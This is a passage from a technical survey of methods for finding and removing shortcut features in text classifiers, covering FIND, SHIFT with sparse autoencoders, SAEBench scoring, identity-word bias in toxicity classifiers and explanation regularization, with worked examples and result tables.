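With $b = 0$, the score for atheism is 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.7 = 1.5, and the score for Christianity is −1.5. Softmax turns these into a probability of 0.95 for atheism. The workers' answers match the weights for two features but not for the names, so FIND masks that column:

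$$W \odot Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.8 & -0.7 \\ -0.9 & -0.8 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix} \odot \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 & -0.7 \\ 0 & -0.8 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The scores become −0.3 and 0.3. The probability of atheism drops to 0.35, and the classifier now gives the correct label.

The remaining weights were learned alongside the disabled feature, so they may no longer be the best ones. FIND therefore freezes the feature extractor and fine-tunes the output layer on the original training data. The mask stays in place. For one training text, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss $L$ with respect to the weight of feature $i$ for class $c$ is

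$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ci}} = (p_c - y_c)\,Q_{ci}\,f_i$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the example, the Christianity weight of the third feature has a gradient of (0.65 − 1) × 1 × 1.0 = −0.35, so training increases that weight. The gradient for the names feature is zero because $Q_{ci}$ is zero, and fine-tuning can't bring the feature back.

Freezing the extractor also stops the network from learning a new filter for names. This is an advantage over deleting "keith" and retraining the whole model, which lets the model rely on other names instead. But the training texts still contain the shortcut, so fine-tuning can increase the weight of any remaining filter that partly responds to names.

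### Testing people's judgement of features

Before trying to repair a classifier, Lertvittayakumjorn et al. checked whether people could tell good features from bad ones. They trained CNNs on 500 Yelp restaurant reviews, labelled positive or negative, and on 100 Amazon reviews from four product categories. They kept the training sets small so that some features would be useful and others would overfit.

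For Yelp, workers rated whether each cloud mostly or partially conveyed one sentiment, or neither. An answer scored from −2 to 2 depending on how well it agreed with the feature's output weights. The Amazon questions had simpler options, since there were more classes. The researchers sorted the 30 features by average score into a top, middle and bottom ten, and disabled each group in turn. The table gives accuracy on the test reviews, averaged over three models:

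| Disabled features | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.720 | 0.825 |
| Top ten | 0.660 | 0.738 |
| Middle ten | 0.695 | 0.779 |
| Bottom ten | 0.742 | 0.817 |
| Top and middle ten | 0.570 | 0.536 |
| Top and bottom ten | 0.668 | 0.638 |
| Middle and bottom ten | 0.694 | 0.750 |

Disabling the ten features that people rated best reduced accuracy the most in both tasks. All three groups contained ten features, so the difference must come from which features were disabled. The ratings therefore partly reflected how useful a feature was.

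The evidence that disabling bad features helps is weaker. Yelp accuracy rose by 2.2 points with the ten worst features disabled, but it varied by 4 to 5 points between models with different random starts. Amazon accuracy fell slightly, so even the worst features there seem to have carried some useful information.

The same study gave weaker results on a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text word by word in both directions. Its features can be positive or negative, so each feature had two word clouds, one showing the three words with the highest LRP scores from each training text and the other showing the three with the lowest. On Yelp, disabling the top ten features reduced macro F1 from 0.799 to 0.798, while disabling the middle ten reduced it to 0.785. The ratings worked somewhat better on the Amazon reviews, where disabling the top ten reduced macro F1 from 0.820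 to 0.796 and disabling the middle ten reduced it to 0.801.

Lertvittayakumjorn and her co-authors suspect that the word clouds described the LSTM's features inaccurately. A list of three words can't show how a feature depends on their order or on the rest of the text. The features were also redundant. On Yelp, the model lost less than 4 points of macro F1 even with 20 of its 30 features disabled, which makes it hard to measure whether people chose the right features to disable.

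### Surgeons, nurses and gender

To get a classifier with a known bias, the researchers used the dataset of biographies from *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It contains 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and kept the 28 most frequent occupations, from professors (118,400 biographies) to rappers (1,406). The task is to predict the occupation from the biography without its opening sentence. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred each person's gender from the pronouns, so the dataset has only two gender categories.

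Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. A bag-of-words classifier recognized 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it identified correctly. If a recruiter used such a classifier to find surgeons, it would worsen the existing gender imbalance.

When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, gendered pronouns, and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, the gaps between men and women shrank and overall accuracy stayed about the same, but large gaps remained in some occupations. Other classifiers could still predict a person's gender from the remaining text with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy, where chance was 50%. The most predictive words included "women", "husband" and "mother", and so many others correlated with gender that deleting them all wasn't feasible.

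Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used only the biographies of surgeons and nurses, with 3,832 for training and 1,278 for testing. They measured bias with Dixon and colleagues' false positive equality difference (FPED) and false negative equality difference (FNED), comparing texts that contain male words (such as "he" and "father") with texts that contain female words. A false positive here is a surgeon labelled as a nurse. If each biography contained words of only one gender, FPED would equal the difference between the two groups' false positive rates. A male surgeon whose biography mentions his wife counts in both groups, so FPED only approximates this difference.

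The same experiment on abusive language used 10,144 training texts from a Twitter dataset by Waseem and Hovy. The classifiers had to separate racist and sexist tweets from the rest, and they tended to label harmless tweets that mentioned women as abusive. For both tasks, workers were instructed not to treat gender words as evidence for either class.

| Task and version | Features disabled | FPED | FNED | Macro F1 |
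|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, crowd | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, strict rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abuse, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abuse, crowd | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Abuse, strict rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

On the biographies, the crowd's choices removed about a third of the false positive difference and more than half of the false negative difference. Macro F1 fell by 1.6 points. On the abuse data, the crowd's choices made the gender bias worse, especially for false positives.

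### Why the crowd kept biased features

The researchers looked at the word clouds again and found features that responded to phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". Most workers had said these clouds were relevant to an occupation. The output weights matched the workers' answers, so the features stayed enabled.

The workers weren't exactly wrong, since they had been told to ignore gender words and the phrase is still about surgery without "his". But "his" still affects the filter's output. Jacovi and colleagues show that a filter's score for a phrase is the sum of the scores for each word in its position. Suppose a three-word filter gives "surgical" 2.0, "expertise" 0.6, "his" 0.8 and "her" −0.5. Then "his surgical expertise" scores 3.4 and "her surgical expertise" only 2.1, so the same qualification counts for more in a man's biography. Workers answering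 the question about the word cloud had no way to say that a feature was both relevant and biased.

The abuse classifiers had the same problem. Many of their features responded to phrases that were abusive and also mentioned women, such as "these girls are terrible", and the crowd kept them. This may also explain why the bias increased. With 12 other features disabled, the output layer had to rely more on those that mixed abuse with gender, and fine-tuning on the same biased tweets could increase their weights further. Lertvittayakumjorn and co-authors had hoped that judging whole features would avoid the local decision pitfalls that Wu and colleagues described, but here reasonable decisions about single features still produced a more biased model.

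The researchers then asked one annotator to follow a stricter rule and disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender word, even if the phrases were also relevant to the task. On the biographies, this disabled 12 of the 30 features, only slightly more than the crowd had disabled. Bias fell much further while macro F1 stayed almost the same, so the choice of features mattered more than their number.

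On the abuse data, the strict rule disabled 18 features and lowered macro F1 by 4 points. FPED and FNED were slightly below the original model's, by about as much as the results varied between the three models. The researchers also tested the abuse classifiers on comments from Wikipedia. The crowd's choices increased the bias there too, while the strict rule reduced FNED, left FPED about the same, and lowered macro F1 by about 1 point.

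The strict rule needs very little human judgement, since a program with a list of gender words could apply it to the word clouds. But someone has to know in advance that gender is the problem, and one attraction of FIND is that people can notice faults nobody had anticipated.

### From newsgroups to web pages

The last experiment again used the Christianity and atheism posts in 20 Newsgroups. The researchers removed the headers and footers, trained CNNs on 863 posts, and tested them on other posts and on the religion dataset of web pages that Ribeiro and colleagues had collected.

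Many of the prominent words in the atheism clouds were names, including Keith, Gregg and Schneider. The crowd's answers disabled an average of 14.33 features, almost half of the total. Macro F1 on the web pages rose from 0.731 to 0.799, mostly because the F1 score for atheism rose by about 15 points. Macro F1 on the newsgroup posts fell from 0.853 to 0.828.

This result is encouraging because the workers had to answer only one question about each of 30 clouds, and their answers dealt with many names at once. It would be more convincing if the researchers had also tested disabling the same number of features at random. A model with half its features gone might transfer better just because it has less capacity to fit the quirks of the training posts.

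The researchers also trained sentiment classifiers on 3,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. These data have no shortcut as obvious as a poster's name, and the crowd rejected only six features. One of them responded to phrases of the form "my … year old", as in "my 3 year old son loves this", which often occurred in positive reviews. After the rejected features were disabled, macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on other clothing reviews, but rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews, from 0.793 to 0.797 on reviews of mixed products, and slightly on Yelp. The changes were small because most of the features were already relevant to sentiment. (The macro F1 scores in FIND are sometimes higher than the average of the class F1 scores, so the formula probably differs slightly from the one given earlier.)

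### Features with several meanings

FIND can only keep or disable a whole feature, which is a problem if the feature responds to several unrelated patterns. Jacovi and colleagues found that this is common in text CNNs. They took the phrases that strongly activated a filter and grouped them by how much each word position contributed to the score. For one filter in a Yelp classifier, the phrases formed two groups. The larger group had 83% of the phrases and contained praise such as "was super intriguing". The other 17% included phrases that began with "go wrong", which in restaurant reviews usually follows "can't" or "won't".

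Both of those patterns indicate a positive review, so that filter does no harm. But if one group were about surgery and the other about fatherhood, any decision about the filter would be a compromise, because the mask can't switch off one group without the other. Separate word clouds for the two groups would reveal the problem but not solve it. Lertvittayakumjorn et al. suggested combining FIND with methods that train features to have separate meanings. Later researchers used sparse autoencoders to split a trained model's features into more specific ones.

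Word clouds also tend to omit the words that a filter scores negatively. Jacovi and colleagues showed that these scores can be strongly negative. In a classifier of electronics reviews, one filter gave "'m really pleased" a score of 9.5 but "'m not pleased" only 4.24, because it scored "not" negatively. Max-pooling rarely selects phrases that a filter suppresses, so they hardly appear in its cloud. A filter that gave "her" a negative score before "surgical" could therefore have a cloud with no female words, and even the strict annotator might miss the bias.

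The word clouds also pose a privacy risk, since they consist of phrases from the training data and could expose sensitive text to the people who inspect them.

### Larger models

BERT-base has 768 features before its output layer, compared with 30 in the CNNs. If ten workers judged each feature's word cloud, inspecting them all would take 7,680 answers. Lertvittayakumjorn and co-authors suggested instead disabling attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different words. Their published code supports only CNNs.

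Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, reduced the number of features that someone has to inspect. They kept the pretrained network and fitted a new output layer with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on the weights $\beta$ to the training loss:

$$\lambda\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|\beta\|_1\right]$$

The second term, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, pushes many weights to exactly zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between its two terms. For a BERT classifier of toxic comments, fewer than ten features per class were enough.

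Picking the features with the largest weights in the normal output layer works less well than using a sparse output layer. On a sentiment task, BERT with its normal output layer had 91.5% accuracy. With only its five highest-weighted features, accuracy was 53.1%, close to chance. With all the features except those five, it was 91.3%, so disabling them in FIND would have changed almost nothing. With the sparse output layer, accuracy was 90.4% using only five features and 50.9% without them, so a person who inspected those five would know what the classifier depended on.

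Wong and colleagues built word clouds for the remaining features with LIME and used them to look for bias in a BERT model that other researchers had trained not to treat identity words as signs of toxicity. Identity words no longer appeared in the clouds for toxicity, but they made up 43% of the words in the clouds for non-toxicity. Appending "christianity" to a toxic comment could lower its score from 0.52 to 0.49 and flip the label to non-toxic. Asking FIND's question would probably expose this fault, since most people would say that a cloud of religions and nationalities could go with either class.

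Researchers have also extended LRP to transformers, and FIND would need this extension to explain transformer features in the same way. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the extra rules required for attention and normalization layers, and notes that early versions left out some of the layers between them. *CRANE* (2026) uses LRP to estimate how much individual neurons in multilingual language models contribute to the output in a given language. These estimates identify neurons worth inspecting, but a person deciding whether to disable one still needs a readable description of what it responds to.

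## SHIFT: disabling sparse features of a language-model classifier

FIND asks people whether a hidden feature is relevant to the task, which they can only answer if the feature has one meaning. Few individual units in a transformer language model have just one meaning. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), which splits the model's activations into a much larger number of more specific features before people judge them.

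### Why single neurons are hard to judge

At each layer, a transformer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is a neuron. Pythia-70M, the small language model in the main SHIFT experiment, has 512 neurons per layer, but text involves far more than 512 concepts. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at once, but each neuron is then part of many unrelated patterns.

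An invented model with two neurons and three concepts shows the problem:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Female pronouns | 1 | 0 |
| Nursing | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Universities | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 reacts to all three concepts. Someone who disabled it to remove gender would also damage the evidence about nursing and universities.

Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to rate how interpretable neurons and sparse autoencoder features were, from 0 to 100. Random neurons averaged 32.6, and the neurons with the most influence on a profession classifier averaged 36.0. Random features averaged 52.8, and the most influential features averaged 81.5.

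### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original vector from that list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

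The encoder multiplies the activations $x$ by a matrix $W_E$, adds constants $b_E$ and sets negative results to zero. Each number in the result, $h$, is the strength of one feature. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of $W_D$, by the feature's strength and adds up the results. The loss's first term penalizes reconstruction errors and its second penalizes the sum of the strengths, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with few features. The columns of $W_D$ must have length 1, because otherwise training could make the second term tiny by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to compensate.

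In the invented model, a token about nursing with strength 2 has the activations (−1, 1.73). An encoder that uses the three directions in the table as its rows and adds no constants computes −1 for female pronouns, 2 for nursing and −1 for universities. ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0. The decoder multiplies the nursing direction by 2, which recovers the original activations.

Each autoencoder for Pythia-70M had 32,768 features, 64 times as many as there were neurons. Marks and his co-authors trained the autoencoders on about 2 billion tokens of general text from The Pile. This training needs no labels, so nobody has to decide in advance which concepts to look for. At the layer the classifier used, an average of 61 features fired on each token.

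### The four steps of SHIFT

The experiment used De-Arteaga and colleagues' biographies, but with a much stronger shortcut than in FIND. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly. A common remedy for shortcuts is to give more weight to the exceptions, but this training set had none. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

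The classifier averaged Pythia's activations over all the tokens in a biography and applied logistic regression to the result. Pythia itself stayed unchanged. SHIFT then had four steps:

1. **Find the influential features.** The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's loss $L$ when its strength $f_i$ becomes zero. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each of about half a million features in 16 autoencoders. A gradient gives an estimate for many features at once:

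$$L(f_i = 0) - L \approx -f_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}$$

For example, if a feature has a strength of 2 and a gradient of −0.3, disabling it should raise the loss by about 0.6. To improve accuracy, the researchers combined gradients from ten points between zero and the feature's actual strength. They kept the 67 features with the largest effects.

2. **Judge them.** The researchers looked at the passages from The Pile that activated each feature most strongly, and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they disabled it. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the profession. One, for example, promoted female-associated language in biographies of women.

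3. **Ablate the irrelevant features.** With $S$ as the set of rejected features and $v_i$ as the direction of feature $i$, each activation vector becomes

$$x' = x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i v_i$$

4. **Retrain the classifier, if necessary.** This step refits only the logistic regression, on the same biased biographies.

### Results on two language models

The researchers later repeated the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, and judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant. The table gives percent accuracy on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy is the share of predictions that match the person's gender when "nurse" counts as female and "professor" as male, so 50% is ideal.

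| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT, ablation only | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
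| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

After ablation and retraining, both classifiers performed about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data. Surprisingly, retraining did not bring the bias back, even though gender still predicted every label in the training set. In Gemma, ablation alone also damaged the information about professions, and the classifier needed retraining to recover.

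Ablating the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the choice of features. The experiments on FIND had no such control. People also chose features about as well as a procedure that picked those with the strongest effect on gender accuracy, though the procedure needed labels that SHIFT does not. The researchers tried inspecting neurons in the same way but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

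The strongest competing method was concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text using only the similarities between its representation and a set of concept vectors. On Gemma, it beat the version of SHIFT without retraining.

SHIFT should in principle expose shortcuts that nobody suspects, but this experiment didn't test that. The people judging the features had designed the gender shortcut themselves and knew what to look for.

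### Deleting the pronouns

An Alignment Forum post, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, raises the more serious objection that the task is too easy to require an autoencoder. Its author deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased biographies and trained a linear classifier on an early layer of Pythia. The classifier's accuracy was 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% in the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. Accuracy depended on the layer, however, and was only 86.5% at the one Marks and his colleagues had used.

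The post also traces most of SHIFT's effect to features of individual words. Ten of the 55 ablated features came from the embedding, which represents each token before the model combines it with its context. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 88.5% and 76.0% for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

This objection seems right about the experiment, since a developer who knows that gender is the problem can delete a few words and skip the autoencoders. But a developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't choose which words to delete, and might discover it by reading through SHIFT's features. Ablating the 45 later features alone still raised accuracy by 22 points, which is weak evidence that the method works beyond single words. A better test would use a shortcut that no short word list can capture, such as the sentiment of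 reviews in a classifier of product types.

Results from other tasks are another reason for caution. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which classifiers built on sparse features did worse than plain logistic regression when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. That study was about detecting concepts, though, and a method that detects concepts poorly can still help reveal what an existing classifier relies on.

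Other researchers have looked for better ways to choose the features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) fits a sparse linear classifier to the features and has a person pick out the gender-related ones. On the biographies, this method needed fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), ablating sparse features in Gemma-2-9B reduced demographic bias without harming the model's ability to recognize demographic groups. The best way to choose the features depended on the bias.

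### A language model as judge

A person can feasibly read examples of 67 features, but this becomes tedious when repeating SHIFT for many classifiers or comparing hundreds of autoencoders. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the person with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each feature, Claude received the five passages that activated the feature most strongly and the five words the feature promoted most. It then rated how closely the feature was related to concepts such as gender or a profession, on a scale from 0 to 4.

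To check the ratings, the researchers labelled 60 examples themselves. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when two raters always agree, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. They had revised the prompt after looking at disagreements on these examples, so agreement on new ones may be lower. The judge often gave a 0 to features that were connected to the concept. If it misses a feature's connection to nursing, SHIFT may remove good evidence.

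The errors had a limited effect on the comparison of autoencoders. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81, and a simpler method of selecting features also worked well. That method trained a separate classifier to predict gender and ablated the features that most influenced that classifier. But it needs gender labels, so it can't discover a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

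Any judge, human or not, also depends on examples that may misrepresent the feature. In the ratings by machine-learning researchers, raters often described a feature by its topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues describe another problem, called feature absorption. A feature may fire on 95% of the words that begin with S but not on the rest, because more specific features fire on those instead. Its strongest examples would all fit the description "words beginning with S", so the judge would have no reason to doubt that description. A person who disabled a "female pronouns" feature with such gaps would leave part of the shortcut in place.

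SAEBench tests feature descriptions separately. GPT-4o mini writes a description of a feature from passages that activate it, and a judge uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages also activate it. Ten of the 14 are random, so answering "none" every time would give about 71% accuracy. Autoencoders for a trained language model scored only slightly higher than autoencoders for the same model with random weights. A good description score is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents something the model has learned.

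### Can a benchmark find the best autoencoder?

SAEBench also turns SHIFT into a score for autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal. Karvonen and co-authors dropped the judge from this test because of its cost and possible biases, and chose the features with the gender classifier instead. The benchmark uses four pairs of professions with gender as the shortcut, and four pairs of product types with the sentiment of the review as the shortcut. The score is

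$$\text{score} = \frac{r - q}{t - q}$$

where $q$ is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, $r$ is its accuracy once the features are ablated, and $t$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended labels. A score of 1 means that ablation recovered all the lost accuracy. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 on Pythia and only 0.30 on Gemma.

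Most types of autoencoder scored worse as their number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, with the number of ablated features held constant. The researchers suspect that larger autoencoders split a concept into several narrower features. If so, a SHIFT user would have more features to find and judge. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features together, generally improved with size.

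Chanin argues that researchers should stop using this score. He built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 autoencoders on them, and added a perfect autoencoder built from those features. When ten features were ablated, 11 of the trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. When 500 were ablated, better autoencoders tended to score lower (the rank correlation between score and true quality was −0.64). On activations from Gemma-2-2B, two of four autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained, even with only ten features ablated.

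Karvonen and colleagues had already warned that their comparisons broke down at 500 features, and they based their main results on 20. With ten features, the score rose with quality in Chanin's main experiment (a correlation of 0.65), but the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across variations of the artificial data. The score is therefore hard to trust for ranking autoencoders. This doesn't invalidate the SHIFT experiments, which measured a repaired classifier's accuracy directly. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* still adopted the score in November 2026, six months after Chanin's paper.

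### What reconstruction error costs

An autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. In the invented model above, suppose that a token combines female pronouns at strength 1 with nursing at strength 2, which gives the activations (0, 1.73). The encoder computes 0 for pronouns, 1.5 for nursing and −1.5 for universities, so only the nursing feature fires. The decoder returns (−0.75, 1.30), which leaves (0.75, 0.43) of the activations unreconstructed. Disabling the pronoun feature changes nothing because it is already zero, but the unreconstructed part still points partly in the pronoun direction. The interference is unusually strong here because three directions share two dimensions, but a milder version can happen in real models.

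The reconstruction errors in Pythia-70M made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. Leaving them out makes the language model worse at predicting the next word. At the layer used by the classifier, replacing the activations with their reconstructions raised its loss by 0.48. Both SHIFT and SAEBench therefore add the error back after ablating the features. This preserves the model's abilities, but it also preserves any trace of the shortcut that the autoencoder missed. In the Pythia experiment, that trace was apparently small, since gender accuracy fell to 54%.

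Reducing the error does not necessarily produce better features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found that one type of autoencoder improved its reconstructions of artificial data without learning the true features. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports mixed results on SAEBench after a short round of extra training. A more targeted approach is to train an autoencoder on text from the relevant domain. In *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), these autoencoders found features that a general one had left in its error, and ablating features selected with gender labels, instead of human judgement, reduced a biography classifier's dependence on gender.

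### Units with names

SHIFT requires interpreting features after training. A concept bottleneck model avoids this by assigning a named concept to each unit beforehand. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024) inserts a layer between a language model and its final linear classifier, and trains each unit of that layer to respond to one concept, such as "human rights violations" in a news classifier. The final prediction is a weighted sum of these units. A user can remove a concept by setting its unit to zero or deleting its weights in the final classifier. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) extends the design to text generation.

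In one demonstration, the researchers switched off the unit "overpriced" in a classifier of positive and negative reviews, so that product quality would count for more. This changed 2,726 test predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that most of those reviews mentioned high prices, which is reasonable evidence that the unit matches its name. The changed predictions aren't evidence that the classifier improved, because a complaint about price is often a good reason to call a review negative.

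A user can switch off a named unit without inspecting examples, but only if someone has put the concept on the list. A classifier of newsgroup posts with units for "belief in God" and "church history" would have no unit for Keith. If his name still affected the prediction, it would do so through units whose names seem relevant to the task, where a user would be unlikely to look for it.

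## Identity words in hate speech and toxicity classifiers

Hate speech and toxicity classifiers often treat words such as "gay" and "Muslim" as evidence that a text is hateful or toxic. Deleting these words, or ablating the features that respond to them, can remove useful evidence, because a group's name is sometimes part of what makes a post hateful. Several researchers have therefore left the words in the text and trained the classifier to rely on them less.

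### How the bias arises

Dixon and colleagues noticed that early versions of a toxicity classifier for comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles, gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of comments were toxic, so these figures imply that roughly 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The classifier could therefore lower its training error by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

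*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan et al., 2019) lists several possible sources of such an imbalance: the people who post, the people who label the posts, and the way researchers choose posts to label. Hate speech is rare in most places, so researchers often search for it by keyword or collect posts from forums where it is common. Both methods can raise the share of hateful posts among those that mention a group.

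Test comments from the same source have the same imbalance, so they hide the problem. Dixon and colleagues therefore generated 77,000 test sentences by inserting identity words into fixed templates. Half of the sentences were harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and half were toxic ("I hate all …"). Every identity word appears in the same templates, so differences in error rates between words must come from the words themselves.

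To reduce the bias, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. They chose the passages so that texts containing each affected word had the same share of toxic examples as the whole dataset, matching short and long texts separately. This lowered the false positive equality difference (FPED) on the templates by 29%, while adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly. Performance on ordinary comments stayed almost the same. The method needs no new labels, but most of the gap between words remained.

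The harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If it automatically removes comments with high scores, people there will find it hard to discuss being gay. If moderators review every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" may even appear sooner than others.

### Adding a penalty to the loss

Explanation regularization changes what the classifier learns from the existing data. Its general form is

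$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{explanation}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for wrong predictions. The second measures how far the attribution scores are from what people consider right, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced this loss for neural networks with the penalty

$$L_{\text{explanation}} = \sum_n \sum_d \left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

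Here $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked input $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$. The derivative measures how much the output changes when that input changes slightly. Ross and colleagues penalized only irrelevant inputs because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient of a relevant input should be. They penalized irrelevant inputs rather than deleting them because people's annotations may be wrong.

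Developers can't safely choose $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out data from the same source, because the shortcut improves accuracy on that data too. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing $\lambda$ until the two terms of the loss are about the same size.

They tested the penalty on images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in training but was random in testing. An ordinary network scored 55% on the test images. With a penalty on the patches, it scored roughly 96%, about the same as that kind of network scored on the original digits. Their experiments with annotated penalties used images and tables of measurements, but no text.

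### A worked example

An invented linear classifier with two weighted words shows how the penalty affects an identity word. The classifier adds up the weights of the words in a text, subtracts 1, and converts the result to a probability of hate with the logistic function. "Gay" and "vermin" each have a weight of 2, so "I am gay" scores 1, which gives a probability of 0.73, and the classifier flags it.

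Suppose the classifier trains on a post that calls gay people vermin. The post scores 3, which gives a probability $p$ of 0.953. The label is "hate", so the gradient of the task loss with respect to each word's weight is $p - 1 = -0.047$. Ordinary training would therefore raise both weights slightly.

The penalty is $\lambda\phi^2$, where $\phi$ is the attribution score of "gay". In this model $\phi$ is simply the word's weight. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalty adds $2\lambda\phi = 2$ to the gradient for "gay". A training step of size 0.5 gives

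$$w_{\text{gay}} = 2 - 0.5(-0.047 + 2) = 1.02, \qquad w_{\text{vermin}} = 2 - 0.5(-0.047) = 2.02$$

Repeating the step on the same post, with the constant fixed at −1, gives:

| Steps | Score of "gay" | Score of "vermin" | Probability for the hateful post | Probability for "I am gay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 2.08 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
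| 3 | 0.37 | 2.16 | 0.82 | 0.35 |

The classifier stops flagging "I am gay" after two steps but still flags the hateful post. As "gay" loses influence, the error on the hateful post grows, so training raises the weight of "vermin".

For a neural network, the penalty needs an attribution method that is fast and differentiable. LIME is too slow, since Ross and colleagues measured 2.6 seconds per explanation on 20 Newsgroups, compared with about half a millisecond for gradients.

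### Integrated gradients

A plain gradient can miss a word that matters. Suppose the output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as a word's vector grows from zero to half its normal size, then stays at 1. At full size the gradient is zero, although the word caused the prediction. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deal with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

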